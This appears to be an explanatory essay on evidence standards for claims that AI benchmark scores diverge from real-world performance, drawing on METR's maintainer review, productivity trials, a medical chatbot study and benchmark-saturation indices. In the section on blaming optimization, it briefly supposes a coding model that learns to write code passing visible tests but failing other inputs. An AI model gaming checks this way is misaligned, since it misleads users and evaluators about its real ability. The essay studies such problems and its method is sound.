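# Standards of evidence for claims that benchmark scores diverge from real-world performance

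## What does it mean to say that benchmark scores have diverged from real-world performance?

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for testing AI systems, with a rule for scoring the results. Researchers use benchmarks to compare systems and track progress over time, and companies quote the scores when they launch products. A common complaint is that the scores no longer reflect what the systems can do in practice. This may well be true in particular cases, but people who make the complaint often mean different things by it, and each claim needs its own evidence.

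### Benchmarks and their targets

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. One of its examples is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. An evaluator gives the model each problem, the model writes an answer, and a script checks whether the final number exactly matches the answer key. The score is the percentage of matches.

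Nobody needs a machine to solve those problems, since the answers are already in the key. The score matters as a stand-in for the benchmark's target, which is the ability or real-world performance that people hope to learn about from it. Here, the target is multi-step mathematical reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) uses tax returns and insurance prices to illustrate that users and policymakers care whether a system can do mathematics and hardly care how it does on any one test.

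Anyone who claims that a benchmark score has diverged has to say what it has diverged from, because people draw conclusions from scores that may be close to what was tested or far from it. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) gives the example of a system that does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone might conclude that the system can also solve linear algebra exercises from a textbook, which is a short step that anyone with the textbook can check. Concluding that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert is a much longer step, and there is no single direct way to check it.

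The same benchmark score can be used to estimate two different quantities. NIST's *New Report* (2026), an announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are less certain because the test's writers might have drawn a different sample of questions, so two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Statisticians call the quantity a study sets out to estimate its estimand. Neither of NIST's estimands is real-world performance, because questions similar to GSM8K's are still tidy word problems.

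### Reliable and still invalid

Benchmark researchers have borrowed two terms from psychologists, who have long had to test for things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or extraversion. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports conclusions about the ability it is meant to measure. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. People can easily mistake reliability for construct validity because consistent scores feel trustworthy.

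A benchmark score can be reliable without measuring the skill it is meant to measure. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tests eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. In one block of 452 questions, the finding named in the question was always present, so a program that always answers Yes would score 100% on that block every time. That score is perfectly reliable, but it is worthless as a measure of reading X-rays because the program never looks at one.

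Something close to this happens with real models. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model that receives the image, answered Yes to every question it answered at all. A language model that saw only the text of the questions scored 91.8% on the block, ahead of the multimodal systems that used the X-ray. The text-only model did much worse when both answers occurred. On 1,400 questions where Yes was right 650 times and No 750 times, it scored 46.4%, which is worse than always answering No.

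In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found a flaw that is much harder to spot than a block of questions with only one right answer. They trained a small text-only model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out test questions, it beat every leading multimodal model in the comparison, and beat human radiologists by more than 10% on average. The underlying model came out a year before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorized the test. It had picked up cues in the wording and structure of the questions. A model can therefore get a top score without being able to read X-rays. This does not prove that the other systems earned their scores the same way, and Lotfinia and colleagues found four systems whose answers followed the image at least part of the time.

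Salaudeen and colleagues stress that validity is a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score, and the same score can support a modest conclusion but not an ambitious one. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, a 2026 paper on tests of common sense, separates a dataset's internal quality from its criterion validity, which is whether differences between models on the test correlate with differences in outcomes outside it. Correcting every wrong label therefore does not establish criterion validity.

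### Four claims that people run together

Complaints about benchmarks often combine several different problems. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) discusses SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark that OpenAI released in August 2024 and retired in February 2026, as the most visible case of a wider problem. That problem includes contamination (test items, or close variants, in a model's training data), errors in the answer key, and scores that reflect pattern matching. These don't necessarily all inflate scores, since a wrong answer key can make a good model look bad.

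In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever made a claim about a gap and a claim about its cause without separating them. He described a disconnect between test results and real-world performance, and suggested that researchers may cause it by designing training tasks with the tests in mind. He also conceded that nobody yet quite understands what the disconnect means.

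Remarks like these contain at least four claims. In the table, B is the benchmark score and M is an external measure, which measures the target without reusing the benchmark's items, grader or selection rule.

| Claim | Estimand |
|---|---|
| The score overstates the level of performance | The average of B − M over a stated group of systems |
| The score ranks systems wrongly | The share of pairs of systems that B and M put in opposite orders |
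| The score rises faster than the target | The change in B minus the change in M, between two stated dates or model versions |
| Optimizing for the benchmark caused the gap | The gap a system has after the optimization, minus the gap the same system would have had without it |

Any of the first three can be true while the others are false. For example, a benchmark that overstates every system's performance by ten points still ranks the systems correctly, so a buyer can use it to choose between two products. If the gap stays at ten points year after year, scores and real-world performance rise together. The gap may also have nothing to do with optimization, because the test's writers may have chosen tasks that are easier than real-world ones.

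The causal claim can be true even when the training has made the model better. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with a benchmark in mind, and as a result the score goes up by six points and the target by four. The training has caused a two-point gap.

Three of the four rows involve subtraction, which only works on a common scale. If a model solves 80% of the problems on a coding benchmark and makes programmers 12% faster, the difference of 68 is meaningless. Even two success rates may not share a scale. If a model solves 80% of benchmark problems and 50% of real programming jobs, the jobs may just be harder, and nobody who understood the test would have expected 80% on both.

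In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) define the gap as the absolute difference between benchmark score and competence at the target, and warn that this difference is meaningful only when the two share a defensible scale. The absolute value also omits the sign, so it can't show whether a score overstates or understates performance. Where no such scale exists, they suggest other quantities, including disagreement in rank and a calibration curve, which records the external result that has usually gone with each score. If earlier models that scored 80 completed half of a set of real jobs, and a new model that scores 80 completes a third of the same set, the new score is too high by the standard of the old ones, even though jobs and test items share no scale. Comparing ranks is easier still, because it requires only that models can be ordered on each measure.

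Ulurmak and Kurban's definition of divergence is too loose in one respect. It includes cases where the score improves while the target stagnates, worsens or "remains uncertain", but an improving score does not show a gap if nobody has measured the target well. They themselves add that identifying divergence requires measuring both the score and the target.

### Splitting a score into parts

Trochim's *Measurement Error*, a page from an online methods textbook, starts with the simplest model of a test, in which an observed score is the true value plus random error. It then divides error into random and systematic parts. A pupil's mood raises or lowers the score at random, and these effects cancel out over many pupils. Loud traffic outside the classroom lowers everyone's score, so averaging over the class does not remove the error. Kearns makes a similar distinction for language models, separating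 the signal shared by several tests of one ability from errors tied to particular questions and from passing errors like a tired test-taker's.

For a benchmark the split looks like this:

B = T + S + E

Here T is the part of the score that it shares with the target, S is a lasting part specific to the benchmark, and E is random noise. In the X-ray example, whatever the text-only model gained from cues in the wording belongs to S. Now take two models, with invented numbers:

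| | T | S | E | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70 | 12 | +1 | 83 |
| Model 2 | 76 | 3 | −1 | 78 |

Model 1 leads the benchmark by five points but is six points worse on the target. Its lead is the sum of −6 from T, +9 from S and +2 from E. Averaging twenty runs of the test would remove most of the noise and bring the scores close to 82 and 79. Model 1 would still be ahead, so the extra runs would only make an evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking.

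These terms distinguish the four claims. Whether scores overstate the level depends on the average size of S. Ignoring noise, the ranking is wrong when a difference in S outweighs an opposite difference in T, as it does here. If a score rises faster than its target, S is growing, and the causal claim is about what made S grow.

S can also be negative. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require structured output such as JSON. A correct answer in the wrong format gets no credit, so the score understates the model's ability to answer the questions.

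Repeated runs show how large E is, but they cannot separate T from S, however many there are. Doing so takes an external measure, because moving ten points from one to the other leaves B unchanged. There is some evidence that noise between runs can be the smaller problem. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a study of how stable language models' reasoning results are, attributes only 1.2% of the variance to reruns when it compares reasoning strategies and 0.6% when it compares models. It attributes far more to the difficulty of individual questions and to particular systems doing better on particular benchmarks or questions. Such differences between systems are not the same as S, since a system may really be better at one subject than another. About a quarter of the variance remained unexplained, and some of that could be noise at the level of single questions.

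The equation is a simplification. It assumes that the parts are additive and that T and M share a scale, and it doesn't account for the fact that a score cannot exceed 100%. The external measure will also have its own noise and peculiarities.

### How often benchmark makers supply the evidence

The review by Bean and colleagues is the broadest survey of what benchmark papers report. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, and 29 expert reviewers checked the remaining 522 by hand. They kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

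Only 16.0% of the 445 papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For the rest, a reader cannot easily tell whether a two-point lead is more than E. As for S, 53.4% presented some evidence of construct validity, though the reviewers set a low bar, under which an argument that the design captures what users want could count. A comparison with a more realistic setting, the nearest thing in the review to an external measure, appeared in 31.2%. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as harmlessness.

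These figures show how often evidence is missing, not how many benchmarks are bad. A paper can omit error bars and still describe a test that tracks its target very well. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without going through a conference, some of which matter a good deal in public argument. When two reviewers coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement).

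*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviews about 100 studies that criticize benchmarking and finds many of the same weaknesses, along with misaligned incentives and the gaming of results. Because it collected studies of shortcomings, it can show what kinds of problems exist but not how common they are. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, profiled in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

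### What it takes to blame optimization

Goodhart's law, which comes from economic policy, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people turn it into a goal. For a benchmark, this would mean that the harder developers work to raise the score, the less accurately the score reflects what the benchmark is meant to measure.

The law is a general warning and doesn't establish cause, though people often cite it as if it did. Even the four types of failure that later writers have distinguished within it are only candidate explanations until someone has evidence for one of them. In Ulurmak and Kurban's version for benchmarks, the score *may* outpace the target when developers repeatedly use a benchmark to select models and the benchmark contains errors that a model can exploit. In terms of the equation, if there is little S to gain, developers can raise B much only by raising T, so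 the model improves.

They distinguish four levels of evidence. A coding model with an impressive score will do as an illustration.

- A measurement symptom is something odd about the scores themselves, such as top systems bunching together, judges disagreeing, or the model's score falling when someone rewords the prompt.
- A selection association links the symptom to repeated choice. Perhaps the fall is larger for models whose developers tried out many checkpoints (saved versions from the course of training) on the benchmark and kept the best.
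- An intervention result comes from changing something on purpose. Researchers might take one base model, train some copies towards the benchmark and others not, and then compare both the scores and the performance on an external coding task.
- A mechanistic account explains, in addition, how the change produced the effect, and survives tests against rival explanations. The researchers might show that the trained copies had learned to write code that passes the visible tests and fails on other inputs.

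Ulurmak and Kurban allow causal language only for intervention results and mechanistic accounts. This is because the causal estimand, in the last row of the table of claims, compares a system with a version of itself that did not go through the optimization. Outsiders never see that version, only finished models from different companies. A developer that tests hundreds of checkpoints on a benchmark probably also has more computing power and different training data, and either could affect both the score and the gap. A factor like this, which influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, is called a confounder. Researchers keep confounders out by varying one thing while holding the base model, the data and the test procedure as constant as possible. A symptom alone, such as top scores bunching together, is even weaker evidence, because scores also bunch together when all the top models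 have become good at the task.

The scheme is useful, but it is mainly a scale for evidence about causes. It has no separate level for a study that carefully measures the gap without investigating its cause, even though such a study could settle whether a score overstates performance, ranks systems in the wrong order or rises faster than real-world performance does. A paper may also report many symptoms of divergence without measuring real-world performance.

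It is also one proposed standard, from a framework presented as an organizing hypothesis, and the accompanying audit of ten models mainly reaches the two lower levels. The dispute is over the line between association and intervention. Economists and epidemiologists regularly draw causal conclusions from non-experimental data, but people disagree about whether benchmark data can ever support such conclusions. Experiments have a weakness too. Outsiders can retrain a small open model in two ways, but they cannot do that with the commercial models that the argument is usually about, and an effect found in the small model may not carry over to the commercial ones.

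## What counts as an independent measure of real-world performance?

Showing that a benchmark has diverged from real-world performance requires measuring performance on the target directly, because benchmark scores alone don't separate ability at the target (T) from whatever is specific to the benchmark (S). A second benchmark doesn't necessarily help. If a model does badly on the new one, either score could be misleading, or the two may test different skills. An audit that finds broken tasks shows that the benchmark has faults, but not how the models do on real work.

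### What an external measure needs

The outside measure of real-world performance can also be flawed. Salaudeen and colleagues borrow two terms for this from psychological testing: criterion contamination, when something irrelevant affects the measure, and criterion deficiency, when the measure leaves out something relevant. Deficiency is common in coding. SWE-bench uses real bug reports, but Reiter points out in *Do LLM coding benchmarks measure real-world utility?* that its automated tests don't measure whether code is clear, secure and fast, how long it takes to debug, or how well the model works with human developers. An external measure built on the same kind of tests would omit the same things.

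To be convincing, an external measure needs:

- Its own items. If a model saw the benchmark's answers in training, asking better judges to grade those answers won't reveal it.
- Its own grader. Code that exploits a weakness in a set of tests will pass again if the external measure uses the same tests.
- Tasks and outcomes that researchers chose before they saw any results. Anyone who goes looking for jobs that a model failed will find some, however good the model is.
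- Repeated measurement, over enough tasks and judges that luck doesn't decide the result.
- A known error rate. Researchers can estimate it by trying the measure on work whose quality they already know.

These are matters of degree, and even careful studies fall short on some of them.

### How errors hide a gap or create one

An external measure splits into parts in the same way as a benchmark score:

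M = T + C + N

Here C is a lasting error in the external measure and N is its noise. Subtracting M from B = T + S + E gives

B − M = (S − C) + (E − N)

so a lasting error that both measures share cancels out. Suppose a benchmark overstates a model's performance by 12 points, and the external measure also gives the model 10 undeserved points for the same reason. The gap will look like 2 points. This could easily happen with the chest X-ray questions that a text-only model answered from cues in the wording. If a hospital wrote new questions from the same templates, the model would probably do well on those too, and the hospital would conclude that the benchmark was fine.

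Noise in the external measure can create a gap where none exists. If a model can do 70% of jobs of some kind and a researcher tests it on 20 of them, the measured success rate will often be off by ten points and occasionally by twenty. A benchmark score that is exactly right may then look much too high or too low. These errors average out over many models and many jobs.

Errors in pass-or-fail judgments don't always average out. If a model does 90% of jobs properly and scores 90% on the benchmark, a reviewer who never accepts bad work but rejects a third of the good work will accept 60% of what the model does. That looks like a 30-point gap between the benchmark and real-world performance, and more reviews by the same person wouldn't change it.

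Noise also makes two rankings disagree more than they should. If the errors in the two measures are independent, a standard formula from psychometrics gives

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of B × reliability of M)

If the benchmark has a reliability of 0.9 and the external measure has a reliability of 0.5, their correlation will be only about 0.67 even when the benchmark tracks its target perfectly. Someone who didn't know the external measure was that unreliable could easily take the low correlation as evidence of divergence.

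### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

A March 2026 study by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, shows how researchers can deal with a noisy external measure. METR wanted to know what a score on SWE-bench Verified means for real software projects. The benchmark gives an AI agent a bug report or feature request from an open-source project. The agent writes a patch (a set of changes to the code), and automated tests determine whether it passes. In a real project, a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the code, also has to approve the patch.

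METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. Those three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches and decided whether they would merge each one or ask for changes. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and late 2025 (Claude 4.5 Sonnet), all from Anthropic except GPT-5.

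Of those patches, 265 had passed the automated tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to check whether good patches sometimes fail the tests. It found this on only one of the 27 issues involved, although it hadn't picked the 31 patches at random. In its main analysis, METR therefore counted every failed patch as rejected, without a review.

The maintainers knew that some patches came from humans, but METR did not tell them which. This blinding was imperfect because AI code often has a recognizable style, and a maintainer might remember a human patch that was already part of the project. METR also checked whether maintainers became harsher or more lenient after seeing the same issue several times, and found no sign that they did.

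Some of the conditions favored the models. METR removed leftover debugging files from the patches and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally require. However, the maintainers had to work without the automated checks they normally run.

#### The 68% baseline

METR also gave the maintainers 47 human patches that the project had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. Many of the rejected patches were near misses, since the maintainers rated the human patches, on average, as 90% of the way to being mergeable. But with reviewers this strict, even a perfect model would appear to have a gap of about 32 points.

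To correct for this, METR expressed each model's result as a percentage of the human one. The calculation goes as follows.

1. Take the share of a model's patches that pass the tests and that maintainers would merge. Say it is 34%.
2. Divide it by the share of human patches that maintainers would merge: 34 ÷ 68 = 50%.
3. Do the same for the automated tests. Every human patch passes them, so the divisor is 100% and the benchmark score stays as it was.
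4. Subtract the adjusted merge rate from the benchmark score, and average the difference over the five models.

METR reports an average gap of 34.9 points before this adjustment and 24.2 points after it. Together, these figures imply the averages below.

| | Automated tests | Maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Human patches accepted | 100% | 68% |
| AI patches accepted | about 58% | about 23% |
| AI as a share of human | about 58% | about 33% |

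So nearly a third of the raw gap came from the strictness of the reviewers. Some gap was also bound to appear unless the maintainers accepted every patch that passed, because METR counted failed patches as rejections, so the raw merge rate could never be higher than the benchmark score.

Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, and that they never accept bad ones. If they do accept some bad patches, the true share of good AI patches is below 33% and the real gap is wider. If they recognized some human patches and accepted them for that reason, 68% is too high and the real gap is narrower.

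The 68% is also an estimate from just 47 patches, and METR's margins of error do not include that uncertainty. A rough calculation that treats the patches as independent puts the true rate between 55% and 81%. The gap would be about 16 points if the rate were 55% and 30 points if it were 81%. It would vanish only if the maintainers accepted about 39% of good patches, which seems unlikely.

#### A clear level gap and an unclear trend

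The 24.2-point gap has a standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, of 2.7 points. An estimate more than about twice its standard error from zero is unlikely to be pure luck, and this one is nine times its standard error. METR found a gap in all three projects, from 18.3 points in scikit-learn to 43.1 in pytest. The gap also remained when METR replaced the merge decision with a laxer standard that counted a patch if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way there.

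It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. METR fitted a line to the five models' results by release date, once for the tests and once for the maintainers. The maintainers' line rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, with a standard error of 5.5, which is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. When METR kept only the models that were state of the art at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. That estimate is compatible with the maintainers' line rising anywhere from 20 points a year faster than the tests' line to 28 points slower. In scikit-learn, the maintainers' line had a steeper estimated slope than the tests' line.

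The baseline affects the difference in trend too, because a reviewer who rejects a third of good work also hides a third of any improvement. A ten-point gain then shows up as less than seven, so some of the apparent slowdown comes from the reviewers. Without the baseline adjustment, the difference in trend is 15.5 points a year with a standard error of 4.6, which would look convincing.

The study therefore supports the claim that the score overstates the level of performance, at least if someone reads a score of 60% as meaning that maintainers would accept 60% of the model's patches. It only weakly supports the claim that the score is rising faster than the target.

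METR doesn't claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable patches. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer usually revises a patch after review, and better prompting might resolve many of the complaints about style and project standards. For the same reason, METR doesn't treat the result as a fair comparison of AI and human programmers. It also doesn't conclude that benchmarks are uninformative or that people should stop using them to compare models.

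The study also keeps the benchmark's items and replaces the grader. It can therefore detect problems with the grader, but a model that had memorized the original fix would do well on both the tests and the maintainers' review. And since METR didn't compare models that developers had optimized for the benchmark with models they hadn't, the study doesn't show what caused the gap.

#### A smaller comparison from 2025

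For its August 2025 *Research Update*, METR tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR then reviewed 15 of its patches by hand and judged that none was ready to merge. Even the patches that passed the tests would take a human an estimated 26 minutes to fix, on tasks that had taken the original developers 1.3 hours on average. The usual problems were missing tests, poor documentation and bad formatting.

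Reviewers judged none of the 15 patches in the 2025 study mergeable, but only four of those patches had passed the tests. Even if maintainers would merge half of such patches, there would be a one in sixteen chance that they would reject all four. The reviewers were METR staff who knew the patches were AI work, and they had no human baseline to show how strict they were. The tasks were also much bigger than in the 2026 study, with human patches averaging over 500 lines of changed code, compared with about 17. The 2025 result was a good reason to run the 2026 study, but it can't be used to estimate how large the gap is.

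### Programmers with and without AI

A randomized trial can measure how much a model helps people get work done, which a maintainer's verdict on a patch doesn't show. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran such a trial for METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well.

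Each developer listed the tasks in advance and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed. Listing the tasks first matters because other trials count lines of code or completed tasks, and AI can raise both counts without making anyone more productive. It may write longer code that does the same thing, or lead people to split one job into several.

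The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Testimonials from users are therefore a poor external measure, even when the users are experts describing their own work. The trial relied on developers to report their hours, but they also recorded their screens, and the researchers labeled 143 hours of the recordings by hand.

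This trial shows that people's expectations of AI were wrong. Specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted that it would cut working time by 39% and 38%, respectively. Whatever they based this on was a poor guide to how AI would affect veteran developers in large, mature codebases. Becker and colleagues warn against extending the result to other settings or to later models. The trial doesn't prove that coding benchmarks had diverged from real-world performance. The best models of the time could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own, but the share of tasks solved and the percentage change in working time have no common scale. The trial also didn't rank models or follow them over time.

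#### Who took part in the follow-up

A second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers (10 of them from the original trial) and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include zero.

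METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay to $50 an hour, which probably made refusing easier.

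A trial can underestimate the time AI saves if developers choose which tasks to submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time on four of them and makes no difference to the other six. The true saving is 20%. If the developer withholds those four because they would be miserable to do without AI, the trial will find no saving. Using a coin flip to decide which submitted tasks can be done with AI makes the comparison fair for those tasks, but doesn't correct for the ones left out.

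Selection probably affected the original trial as well. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that were important, daunting, or large, open-ended and hard to define. METR believes its later estimates are probably a lower bound on the true benefit. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found an overall speedup of 6%, which rose to about 20% under deliberately generous assumptions about the missing tasks and developers.

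Task time was also difficult to measure. Developers often switched to other work while an agent ran, and some found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

### A model alone and a model in someone's hands

A much larger trial, in medicine, tested the same models both alone and with people. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK invented scenarios, such as a student with a sudden and very severe headache. (Bean also led the review of 445 benchmark papers.) Participants had to choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

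The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. Control participants could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group was significantly better at naming conditions than the people using the models, and about as good at choosing what to do.

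Testing the model alone estimates how often it gives a right answer when given all the facts. The trial estimates how often a person ends up with a right answer after talking to the model, which depends on both of them. The trial's result therefore does not mean that the models' scores overstated their medical knowledge. A clinic that wants software to review complete case notes should care more about how the model does alone. A health service considering a chatbot for the public needs to know how people do with and without it.

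The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, so part of the drop happened before users chose an answer. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, users left necessary information out of their first message. Even when a model suggested the right condition, users often did not include it in their answer.

In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) tried to break down the drop from the 95% that the models achieved alone to 34%. Performance fell to 83% when single messages written by members of the public replaced the doctors' text, and to 64% with a full back-and-forth conversation. They attributed the remaining 30 points to what users did with the advice. They note that the split between the first two steps depends on their order, and that the numbers come from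 one trial and may not apply elsewhere.

If the breakdown is roughly right, a better benchmark could capture about half of the drop by using ordinary people's messages and longer conversations. The other half depends on people's decisions, which researchers can only observe by studying people. Simulating people with a language model didn't work well. When Bean and colleagues had one model play the patient and consult another, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and did well in different scenarios. Exam questions were no better as a guide, since models sometimes scored over 80% on medical licensing benchmark questions matched to scenarios in which their users scored under 20%.

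The trial has limits as an external measure. None of the participants were ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully or panic. The researchers registered their plan for the human experiment in advance but added the tests of the models alone later. They collected the data in late 2024, so the figures describe models that are now very old.

### Realism and control

The more a study resembles real work, the harder it is to tell what produced the result. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) drew on 300 million work events at 718 companies. They found that AI tools raised coding productivity more than they raised firms' output. For AI agents, this was because colleagues couldn't review the code fast enough. Someone who judged the agents by company output alone would partly be measuring the speed of code review. In a report on its survey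 of AI use, METR (2026) also warns that data from everyday use typically suffers from selection effects, because people choose when to use AI.

Some trials give every participant the same small task. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes one in which programmers had to write a simple web server as fast as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, were 56% faster. Using the same task makes the times easy to compare, but Becker and colleagues object that this task is unlike most software work and probably resembles much of the model's training data.

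METR has since moved partway back towards controlled experiments. In a pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group reached the Opus 4.6 group's final result after about 4.4 hours. Since everyone got an AI model and the same task, participants had no reason to avoid the study for fear of working without AI and couldn't withhold the interesting tasks. However, the result covers only one task and doesn't show how people would do without either model.

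Expert review falls between these designs. The work can be real and every model can face the same tasks, as in the maintainer study, but the experts judge a finished product that nobody gets to revise. The results also depend heavily on the experts' standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six current models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's own capabilities index, met Epoch's standard for an employee, though the index may still rank the models correctly.

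Simulated work is easier to repeat than a field trial because researchers can give every new model the same projects. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents projects of the kind that clients pay for, and human judges compare the results with a paid professional's work. According to the website Human Progress, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and Fable 5 has since reached 16.1%, partly because of better software around the model. But a fixed set of projects with a headline score is also a benchmark. If developers start tuning their agents to it, researchers will need another external measure to check it against.

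## What does it show when top models' scores bunch together?

External measures are slow and expensive, so people often look for signs of divergence in the benchmark scores themselves. The best-known sign is that the top models all score about the same. In the leaderboard snapshot used in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), the five best models scored between 98.2% and 99.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, so first and fifth place were five questions apart. All five models may simply be good at this kind of problem, though a critic might say that the benchmark no longer measures mathematical ability.

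### Compression, stagnation and saturation

Score compression means that the top models' scores are too close together to tell the models apart. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark stagnated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable, and saturated if their scores are also close to the benchmark's ceiling. The ceiling may be below 100%, because errors in the answer key can put a perfect score out of reach. Human performance isn't the ceiling, since models that have all overtaken humans may still differ clearly from each other.

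A benchmark's true ceiling is usually unknown, so Akhtar and colleagues use the highest score any model has reached. This makes it hard to tell saturation from stagnation, because models that bunch at the top of a leaderboard are always close to the highest score so far. The top models on LiveBench, a benchmark whose makers regularly replace its questions, are bunched at around 79%. LiveBench gets a higher saturation score than MATH-500, even though its top models still fail about a fifth of its questions. Akhtar and colleagues interpret this as stagnation.

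### How the saturation index works

The index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the gap that chance could produce. For scores s₁ and s₅ on a test of n items, the calculation is:

1. Find the effective number of items, m = √n.
2. Find the standard error of the gap, SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m].
3. Divide the gap by its standard error to get the normalized range, R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.
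4. The saturation index is exp(−R²).

The index is 1 when the top five models are tied and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark's saturation very high at 0.9 or above, high from 0.7, moderate from 0.3, low from 0.01 and very low below that.

Suppose that the top five models on a 1,000-item benchmark score between 92% and 90%. The result depends heavily on the first step.

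| Effective items | Standard error of the gap | R | Index | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √1,000 ≈ 32 | 7.2 points | 0.28 | 0.93 | Very high |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 1.56 | 0.09 | Low |

The models, questions and answers are the same in both rows. The usual formula for the error from sampling questions uses the full n. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of n instead because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the full n would give the largest ones tiny standard errors and make them look unsaturated.

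Reducing n is partly justified because questions often come in related groups, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller measured this effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. But the square-root rule would make the standard error ten times as large. The rule is a compromise that keeps big benchmarks from dominating, and nobody has calibrated it to the actual error of each test.

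The saturation labels can also mislead. Akhtar and colleagues treat two models as distinguishable when their scores differ by more than 1.96 standard errors, which corresponds to an index below about 0.02. Most of the "low" range is above that, so models can fail the test even when saturation is low, as the first and fifth models do in the second row of the table. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, has the opposite problem. Its top models were 11.4 points apart, which is only 1.23 standard errors under the square-root rule but almost nine when the standard error is calculated from all the questions.

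Akhtar and colleagues checked how much these choices matter. When they used the full n, the order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of benchmarks kept the same label. The index is therefore reasonable evidence that one benchmark is more compressed than another, but weak evidence that any particular benchmark is "highly saturated" unless the person citing it also gives the scores and the number of items.

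### What sixty benchmarks have in common

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks, drawn mostly from the reports that AI companies publish with their models. Saturation was high or very high on 29 of them, and very high on 14 of those.

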